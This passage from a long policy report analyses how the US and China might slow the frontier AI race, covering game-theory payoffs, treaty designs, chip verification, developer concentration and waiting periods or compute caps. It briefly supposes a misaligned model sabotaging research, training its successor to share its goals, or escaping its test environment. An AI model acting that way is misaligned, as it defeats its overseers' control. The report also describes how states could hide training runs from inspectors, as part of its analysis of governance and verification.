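- **σ, the uncertainty** about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racer's capability.
- **W, the winner's advantage**, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − W.
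- **C, the cost of uncontrolled AI**, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

Suppose the states are level, σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3). A state that races and wins expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40. If it races while the other pauses, it wins 82% of the time. Each state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
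|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so both pausing and both racing are stable. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust". More generally, a state will match its rival's pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For level states with the other values above, the threshold is 1.59. Below it, both race. A state will pause even against a racing rival only when C reaches 8.86.

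If one state has a lead of 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win without taking risks. The laggard races, because it has a 38% chance of winning if it races and 12% if it also pauses, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.15 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. An American lead could therefore make the US more willing to stop and China less willing to join it.

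The laggard has a small incentive not to pause, which a promise to share the benefits could remove if the laggard believed it. If the loser of a safe race got 0.3 instead of nothing, the laggard would pause whenever C was above 2.19, as it is here.

The model also helps explain what inspection would have to do. When the states are level and C is 3, neither gains by cheating if the other has paused, so inspection only has to reassure each state that its rival has done so. When C is 1, racing against a paused rival yields a payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for pausing, so inspection has to lead to a penalty for cheating.

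The outcome depends on how serious governments think the danger is. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more concerned, citing warnings from experts, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about what a president would give up. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also favours pausing in one respect, by assuming that a pause removes all of the danger and that one of the states still ends up with superintelligence. A government that expects alignment research to fail, or the pause never to end, would value a pause differently.

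If the 15% figure were 1%, the threshold for level states would rise only from 1.59 to 3.76. The rise is this small because the model assumes that a state taking fewer risks also gains less speed, and nobody knows whether that is true.

### Three designs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt development of superintelligence. They drafted a full agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls **Plan S**. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about four times the proposed limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site.

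An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Plan S goes beyond a compute cap by also banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training became three times more efficient each year, as also assumed earlier, then three years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in 67 days. The ban is harsh, but without it the limit on chips would have to keep shrinking until it covered home computers.

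The AI Futures Project's proposal, **Plan A**, is another negotiated international slowdown. Lifland proposes that the US pause and use that time to try to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. Plan B, his fallback if talks fail, includes efforts to slow China down. To control the pace of AI development in general, he prefers capping the compute used for AI research to blocking models that seem unsafe. Under a treaty based on such caps, inspectors would measure how each data centre divides its compute. Two governments that distrust each other could probably agree on that more easily than on whether a model is aligned.

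The third design needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to **sabotage** it. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It differs from Plan S on every point:

| | Plan S | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|
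| What it limits | Training, large groups of chips, and research towards superintelligence | Any project that a rival considers a bid for dominance |
| Who checks | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Each state's own spies |
| After a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Cyberattacks, then possibly strikes on data centres |
| Cost to the parties | Better AI forgone, possibly for decades; the American lead; losses to industry and investors; leaked secrets | Data centres that stay open to attack, and a lasting risk of war |

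Sabotage appeals because it doesn't depend on trust, but each state has to guess what the other will tolerate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a project is a threat. If one attacks a data centre that the other considers harmless, it may start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

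The threat of sabotage also does not require anyone to do safety work. A state could skip every precaution and still avoid sabotage by staying just below its rival's limit. Deterrence might sustain a slowdown, but it would do little to sustain the rest of the alignment tax. It also overlaps with Plan S, which would permit members to disrupt a project that sanctions had failed to stop.

### Verification in practice

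An inspection system for a US–China agreement would probably combine five kinds of evidence:

1. **Declarations.** Each state lists its data centres and the chips in them.
2. **Chip counts.** Inspectors compare the lists with the records of chip factories and sellers, and track new chips as they leave the factory.
3. **Site inspections.** Inspectors with continuous access check whether chips are training new models or only running existing ones. Cameras watch for anyone removing chips, and building checks look for hidden rooms.
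4. **Searches for undeclared sites.** Intelligence agencies use satellite and infrared images, electricity use and suppliers' records. They can then request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a site that the state has not declared.
5. **People.** Inspectors interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so investigators could keep track of many of them.

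Chips with built-in reporting might eventually replace some of the visits, but they are years away.

Either country would have unusually large sums to spend on cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on deceiving inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accepts that a data centre would be hard to find if it were under water, or otherwise well hidden and tightly guarded.

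How large a hidden project could be depends partly on how many of the perhaps one million untraced frontier AI chips a state could gather from their scattered owners. The table shows how many H100s a secret project would need to complete a training run in one year, at the speed assumed earlier and one kilowatt per chip:

| Training operations | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (Plan S limit) | 80 | 0.08 MW |
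| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Satellite searches tend to miss data centres below about 10 megawatts, so a state could probably hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations from them at one site. To hide a larger run, it would probably have to split the work between sites or disguise the building. A strict limit is harder to police because 80 chips fit in a small room, but a breach on that scale would matter less, at least while the research ban held. An agreement meant only to stop anyone from passing today's frontier could concentrate on projects with tens of thousands of chips.

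There seems to be no reliable estimate of how soon inspectors would find such a project. Past arms control is the best guide, and it supports both optimism and pessimism.

#### Counting missiles at the factory gate

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases to check. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the American inspectors measured shipments leaving the plant and could X-ray some of them.

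Chip inspectors could do much the same at the few factories that make or package AI chips. Checking how the chips are used would be harder, because a missile can be identified by its size, but an H100 looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. The INF Treaty also shows why inspections need to continue. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the US later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

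#### A secret weapons programme with thousands of staff

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

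The deception lasted about 14 years, whereas a secret training run could finish within one. A secret AI project would also need far fewer people, so fewer could defect. Intelligence gathering alone would probably be too slow to catch it, so the right to inspect a suspicious site at short notice is one of the most important terms in any agreement.

### Where diplomacy stands

The two governments have agreed in writing to talk about AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) carried a matching Chinese announcement. However, Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American document did not define an incident. A government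 could therefore fail to report a model that escaped its test environment and still claim to have kept the agreement.

Both sides said the next exchange would take place by or in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. They met there on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

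The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work.

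The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for much more. In September he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). A day later he told the Security Council that the framework should include common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He has no power to impose any of this, and the US and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

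| Date (2026) | Subject | Form | Limit on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Regular dialogue | Written, announced by both governments | None |
| September | Incident channel | Written, announced by both governments | None |
| 19 November | AI under human control | Xi's remarks, in China's official account | None |
| 20 November | Humans in military decisions | Bessent's description in an interview | None |
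| 23 November | Global framework within a year | Appeal by the UN secretary-general | None so far |

So far, diplomacy between the two countries has not sustained an alignment tax. The incident channel could still be useful, because an agreement would need officials who already know whom to call when inspectors find something unusual.

### The case against an agreement

American officials have ruled out much of what an agreement would require. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Roussel's model, this is a belief that W is close to 1, which makes pausing harder. Even a willing president would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty. A less formal deal would be quicker, but the next president could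 abandon it.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government has the will to sign Plan S. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, as past arms control did. Whether China would agree is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. But a company's investment plan is weak evidence of what its government would sign, and American companies have also spent heavily while asking for a slowdown.

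American critics have a better argument about secrecy, which is that the same treaty could expose American cheating sooner than Chinese cheating. A worried engineer in California can go to a journalist, a court or a member of Congress, whereas one in China risks prison. Inspectors with a right of entry would reduce the imbalance, as they did with Soviet missiles, but the leaks and defectors that reveal what inspectors miss would still come more readily from the United States.

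A state might also leave openly. Plan S lets existing chips keep running so that people can go on using today's AI. A state with a million H100s could quit the agreement and finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days, probably before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time a state needs to a decade or more, but they judged the loss of existing AI services too great. Their compromise depends on both states being ready to act within weeks, and on a single run not being enough to produce superintelligence.

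Some critics think an agreement would be unwise even if it worked. It would postpone medical and economic benefits, perhaps for decades, and give governments new powers to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is far off, the monitoring would still begin at once, but the danger it guards against might not arrive for a generation.

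## Fewer developers as an aid to coordination

A safety rule is easier to agree on and enforce when it binds three developers instead of ten. If each developer has an 80% chance of accepting a pact and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept is 51% with three developers and 11% with ten. If every developer checks each of the others itself, three developers need six checks and ten need 90.

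With fewer competitors, each developer also bears more of the danger it creates. Suppose the frontier companies are equal in size and worth $6 trillion together, and one of them can rush a release that adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would ruin them all. The expected loss to the industry is $60 billion, but the company that rushes counts only its own share. If rushing would earn it $15 billion, it will hold back in an industry of three, where its share of the loss is $20 billion, and rush in an industry of six, where its share is $10 billion. Even a monopolist, which would bear the whole $60 billion, would ignore the harm to everyone else.

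### How the number of developers affects the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model an industry whose firms share a fixed pool of resources, with each firm dividing its share between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

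When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though winning has a negative expected payoff. For example, suppose the winner has a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 50. The expected payoff from winning is then 30 − 35 = −5. But if a rival wins with an equally dangerous system, the firm expects −35, so it would still rather win. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), says such firms race "because other firms are racing". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

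Gan calculated how the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* changes with the number of developers. The hurdle is the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a developer to accept another month of delay:

| Developers racing | Hurdle (percentage points) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
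| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The hurdle rises with more developers because each one counts a smaller share of the harm and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. By the same formula, a single developer with no foreign rival would choose the coordinated pace without any rule. Going from three developers to two achieves much less. It cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from a common rule that keeps all three developers and sets no limit on delay.

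These figures probably don't describe a merger. Each developer in Gan's model has its own compute, so going from three developers to two removes a third of the industry's compute, as if a company had closed. The fixed pool in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to a merger, where the new company keeps both sets of chips. Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may race less hard once there are more than three, but the total risk still rose with every developer Gan added, up to five.

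### How rules could reduce the number

Safety rules can unintentionally drive out small developers because some compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. The paperwork required today costs too little to have much effect, even on the smallest companies that the state laws fully cover. Strict security requirements could matter more, since a small developer with a dangerous model needs the same level of protection as a large one.

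Licensing delays releases. An established company can live on sales of its older models during the wait, while a newcomer may have nothing to sell. Large developers lose money too. A post on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) points out that they recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay cuts into that period. If all competitors wait equally, though, the profitable months are mostly postponed rather than lost. The loss is greatest when a foreign or exempt rival keeps releasing models.

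Governments could also let developers merge, but merger policy currently discourages this. American regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two merge, the score rises to 2,800. Under the 2023 federal guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the score by more than 100 points to above 1,800. The companies would have to rebut that presumption, and a safety benefit to the public may not count as a rebuttal.

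The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants regulators to use similar thresholds when they judge collaborations. In comments to the competition authorities, a16z (2026) supported explicit protection for joint work on AI evaluation and for sharing information about misuse, but said that sharing plans for future prices, output or innovation should remain "highly suspect".

### When pooling makes the race more dangerous

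Developers can also share resources without merging. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that such sharing can increase the total danger, and proposes a fee to correct this.

The argument builds on Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, who models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a player's system, I the cost of deploying first, π the probability that the system is safe, D the damage if it is not, and S the follower's share of the market. The payoffs are

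- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: SπV − (1 − π)D

D again cancels out when a player compares the two, so deploying first becomes the better choice once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). But deploying first has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). With I = 1, D = 20, π = 0.8 and S = 0.2, these thresholds are 2.1 and 7.8. When V is between them, a range Tan calls the Suicide Region, each player deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects a loss.

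Now suppose both systems are worth 1.8, and the players pool their compute and data, which raises the value of each system by 20%, to 2.16. Both systems are now past the first threshold, so the players deploy them sooner and after less safety research, which makes the world less safe.

In Kapelko's scheme, a neutral matchmaker finds compatible partners, arranges the contracts and checks compliance. It charges a fee equal to the extra damage the deal is expected to cause (a Pigouvian tax). If a deal brings deployment forward by three months, and each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee is 3 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $30 billion. Developers would drop any deal worth less to them than its fee, and the fees from the remaining deals would pay for alignment research. Kapelko proves that, under the model's assumptions, this research eventually closes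 the Suicide Region.

The scheme is voluntary, which limits the fee. If two companies could arrange the same deal privately for $2 billion, they would have little reason to pay $30 billion. Kapelko answers that the matchmaker would exclude anyone who went around it, and that exclusion is a serious threat in a small industry, where companies expect to need each other again. But the threat would have to outweigh a very large saving. A compulsory charge on pooling and mergers would probably be more dependable, though it would require authority that Kapelko hoped to do without.

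The research must also not speed up AI capabilities. If too much of the money ends up advancing them, arranging more deals makes matters worse. Felstead recommends that developers collaborate specifically on safety research, which should shorten the race less than sharing chips would. However, some safety research also makes models more useful.

### One project or several

A government could end the domestic race by putting all frontier development into one project. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes something close to this, but only if the companies fail financially. The US would then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. According to the essay, failure is plausible because models are expensive, lose their value within months, and compete with free ones that are nearly as good.

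Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in a smaller step, a public project that puts safety before speed while private companies continue developing AI. The project adds a competitor, but in their model it can make the companies more cautious. The Harris School of Public Policy says Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

An international project would reduce competition the most, since it could also end the race between countries. The nearest precedent is a 1946 US proposal for an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the US keep its bombs until controls were in place. China might similarly object to joining a project while American companies were ahead.

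Whether one project is safer than several depends partly on what it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned system. If any such system causes a catastrophe, the risk is 10% with one project and 27% with three. If one aligned system is enough to contain the misaligned ones, a catastrophe with three projects requires all three to fail, and the risk is 0.1%. The case for several projects therefore depends on people noticing the first failure and surviving it.

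*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the extreme form of a single point of failure, in which one AI system comes to dominate all others and the future depends almost entirely on the values its builders gave it. In a more ordinary failure, the June export order took Anthropic's best models offline. Customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, but they would have had no alternative to a single national project. A single project could afford better security than several companies, but a thief would need to break into only one place to steal the most advanced work.

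Whoever controls the only frontier project could use it against political opponents, and recent events make this a practical concern. The Economic Security Project recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contractual limits on military use of its models. The president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that allowed use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic could refuse and keep selling to other customers, but the government could replace the head of a national laboratory who refused.

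Supporters of a public project can answer that private executives are not accountable to voters at all. Courts, a legislature with access to the project, and a rule that several officials must approve dangerous uses would reduce the risk of abuse. But a government would need to establish those limits before it created the project, because it would have less reason to accept them afterwards.

Merging American companies into one national project would leave China as a rival, and may make the remaining race more intense. In Gan's model, the hurdle for two developers is 5.0 points, but it would be 9.5, higher than for three companies, if arriving early mattered twice as much to governments as it does to companies. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in such a race or in the ambiguous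 period before AGI arrives. However, two governments can sign a treaty and inspect each other's sites, and inspectors would have less to watch with only two projects. National projects therefore look much more useful as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Critics from very different political positions suspect the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture.

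Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that no developer can train one excellent model and keep profiting from it, because a rival soon offers a better one and customers can easily switch. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change suppliers with a click if prices rose. The companies could escape this pressure only by agreeing to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids such a pact and Chinese open-weight models would undercut it. Doctorow suspects that talk of superintelligence could win them government permission for the pact, along with protection from China.

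Investors in start-ups make a related argument. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which new entrants need "fleets of lawyers" (Fortune (2023)). His partner Ben Horowitz, who is concerned about restrictions on open models, defends them as critical for security, innovation and competition in Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026), and discusses what happens if a handful of developers come to dominate. Their firm would profit from lighter rules. It is harder to say the same of Joe Lonsdale, because he is an investor in Anthropic, but he also warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026)).

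Karpf describes how pay could lead to the capture of embedded evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that an evaluator who does similar work there for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf expects such monitoring to fail unless a government requires it.

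Amodei answered the general charge by saying that it depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune (2026)). According to Lawfare, he has also repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The state laws largely do this through their revenue thresholds. A company may also want a common rule for its own benefit without wanting a cartel, since in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model such a rule lets every firm spend more on safety without falling behind.

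There is little evidence so far that AI safety rules have favoured the leading developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models. But they wrote in May, when California's law was four months old and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the cost of training is a far more likely cause of that dominance. Favouritism between large companies is better documented, as when OpenAI gained a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had lost. Stricter rules could still entrench the leading developers, especially if licences were slow to obtain or expensive.

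A government that accepted fewer developers for the sake of safety could limit what those developers gain from having fewer competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar model providers from using prices, speed or quality of service to hold back the start-ups that depend on them. The providers could still agree to a slower pace under a law.

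## How large a delay a regime could impose

The largest alignment taxes now under discussion would delay developers. A waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to build better ones for a fixed time. A research compute cap would limit the share of its chips that a company could use to make AI more capable. Safety-case pacing would hold a model back until its developer had made a convincing argument that it was safe.

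### Waiting periods

Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. It would work in three steps:

1. A company finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones, and the clock starts.
2. Until the period ends, the company's researchers have to use older models for any work on future ones.
3. The company may then use the new model for that work. If this produces another big improvement, a new clock starts.

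The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

Suppose a company needs six months to build a new model with the help of its latest one, but works half as fast with the previous model. If it must wait two months before using the latest model, it does only one month's work in that time. Five months' work remains, so the new model arrives after seven months instead of six. After four such rounds, the company is four months behind. If it worked 90% as fast with the older model, each wait would delay it by only about six days.

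The rule therefore slows AI development only a little while models improve slowly, and much more if each one is a far better researcher than the last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests a wait of perhaps nine months, counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object to a rule that would hardly affect anyone if they are right. A wait also postpones the time when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

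Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as work on future ones. They would also need to know about all the company's chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

### Caps on research compute

A cap limits research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one that a company would follow in five steps:

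1. It logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took.
2. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, and converts different kinds of chip into a common unit.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of the projects it didn't count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.
5. It moves compute to customers and safety research until capability research is below the cap.

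In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company advances its capabilities more slowly but has more to sell, at least until a rival offers a better product.

A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough estimate of the effect. It makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. If a cap cut research compute from 66% to 15% of the total and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to (15/66)^0.45, or 51%, of its former speed. The real drop would be larger, because the AI systems that contribute labour run on the same chips. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI (METR estimates 80%) and most of the rest to more research compute, which strengthens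 the case for caps if Tadepalli is right.

Researchers can still look for ideas that need few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods behind two leading models and was doubtful about what compute caps alone could achieve. But for the improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount required doubled each year.

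Companies could also label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that they publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety. A company that hid capability research in its safety work would then pay for that research and give the results to its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

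On the proposal's website, Larsen and Dean argue that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that is 6% of all compute, a developer capped at 15% might be using 21%.

### Blocking a model until its safety case is accepted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under safety-case pacing, a company submits one before it deploys a model, and outside auditors look for weaknesses. If the argument doesn't convince them, the company must halt development until it answers their concerns. The delay could be a week for a model with strong evidence of safety, or indefinite for one that nobody understands.

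*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's two main objections to this approach. First, blocking deployment may slow AI development too late, and thieves could steal a company's research before it had deployed anything dangerous. Second, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to approve, and might endorse what the company already planned to do. Counting chip-hours, by contrast, doesn't require an auditor to decide whether a model is aligned.

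The group prefers caps partly because of what it thinks regulators can do now. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in the summer, it called a ceiling on each company's risk its best guess at the ideal system. A constant cap slows safe and dangerous work alike, and most of the delay comes early, when models are weaker. Delay is more useful later, when AI can do more of the safety research. A risk ceiling also rewards a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but less efficient design. However, a hostile government could abuse subjective risk assessments to punish one company, which is harder with a cap that applies equally to all.

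The summer proposal gave 1% a month as an example of a ceiling on existential risk. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. Over 30 months it would be 60%. A regulator that lengthened development would therefore have to lower the monthly ceiling, and assessors would have to measure very small differences in risk.

Amodei has more confidence in blocking models. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The delay would then depend on the danger, which fits Amodei's view that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. The think tank IFP also favours a conditional approach, in which companies would move resources away from risky automated research only after crossing a defined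 threshold.

Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block a model, despite the disputes this would cause, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post (elifland and romeo, 2026), rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two as best. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later.

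### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to an incident. It also moved staff to safety work and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier.

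Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimated that delaying training by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because other research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use what it learns when training starts.

The waiting periods achieve more. Lifland measured their effect on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

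| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

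Changing one assumption can matter more than any of these waiting periods. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the model to distinguish two skills: predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, and judging whether a good test score reflects anything of real value. With no imposed delay, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if AI learns both skills quickly, but 20 months later, in February 2029, if it learns the second slowly because that skill is hard to measure.

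Anthropic may be giving up a lot for two or three days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the modelled delay excludes any benefit from better security. The extra weeks would be worth far more if they prevented the theft of a frontier model.

### How much of the lead a delay uses up

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay doesn't use up that lead month for month, because followers learn from the leader. They train on its models' answers and copy its methods, so they slow down too when it has less to copy. As a simple illustration,

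remaining lead = L − D(1 − f),

where L is the lead at the start, D is the delay in months, and f is the share of the delay that also slows the followers. If L is 9, D is 4 and f is 0.5, the leader keeps 7 months.

The AI Futures Project's estimates give some idea of f. It put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The lead runs out when D = L/(1 − f), so f is 0.33 for an 8-month lead and 0.67 for a 4-month lead. With f at 0.5, the proposals would leave these leads if every American developer followed them and China did not:

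| Proposal | Delay (months) | Lead left from 9 months | Lead left from 6 months | Lead left from 3 months |
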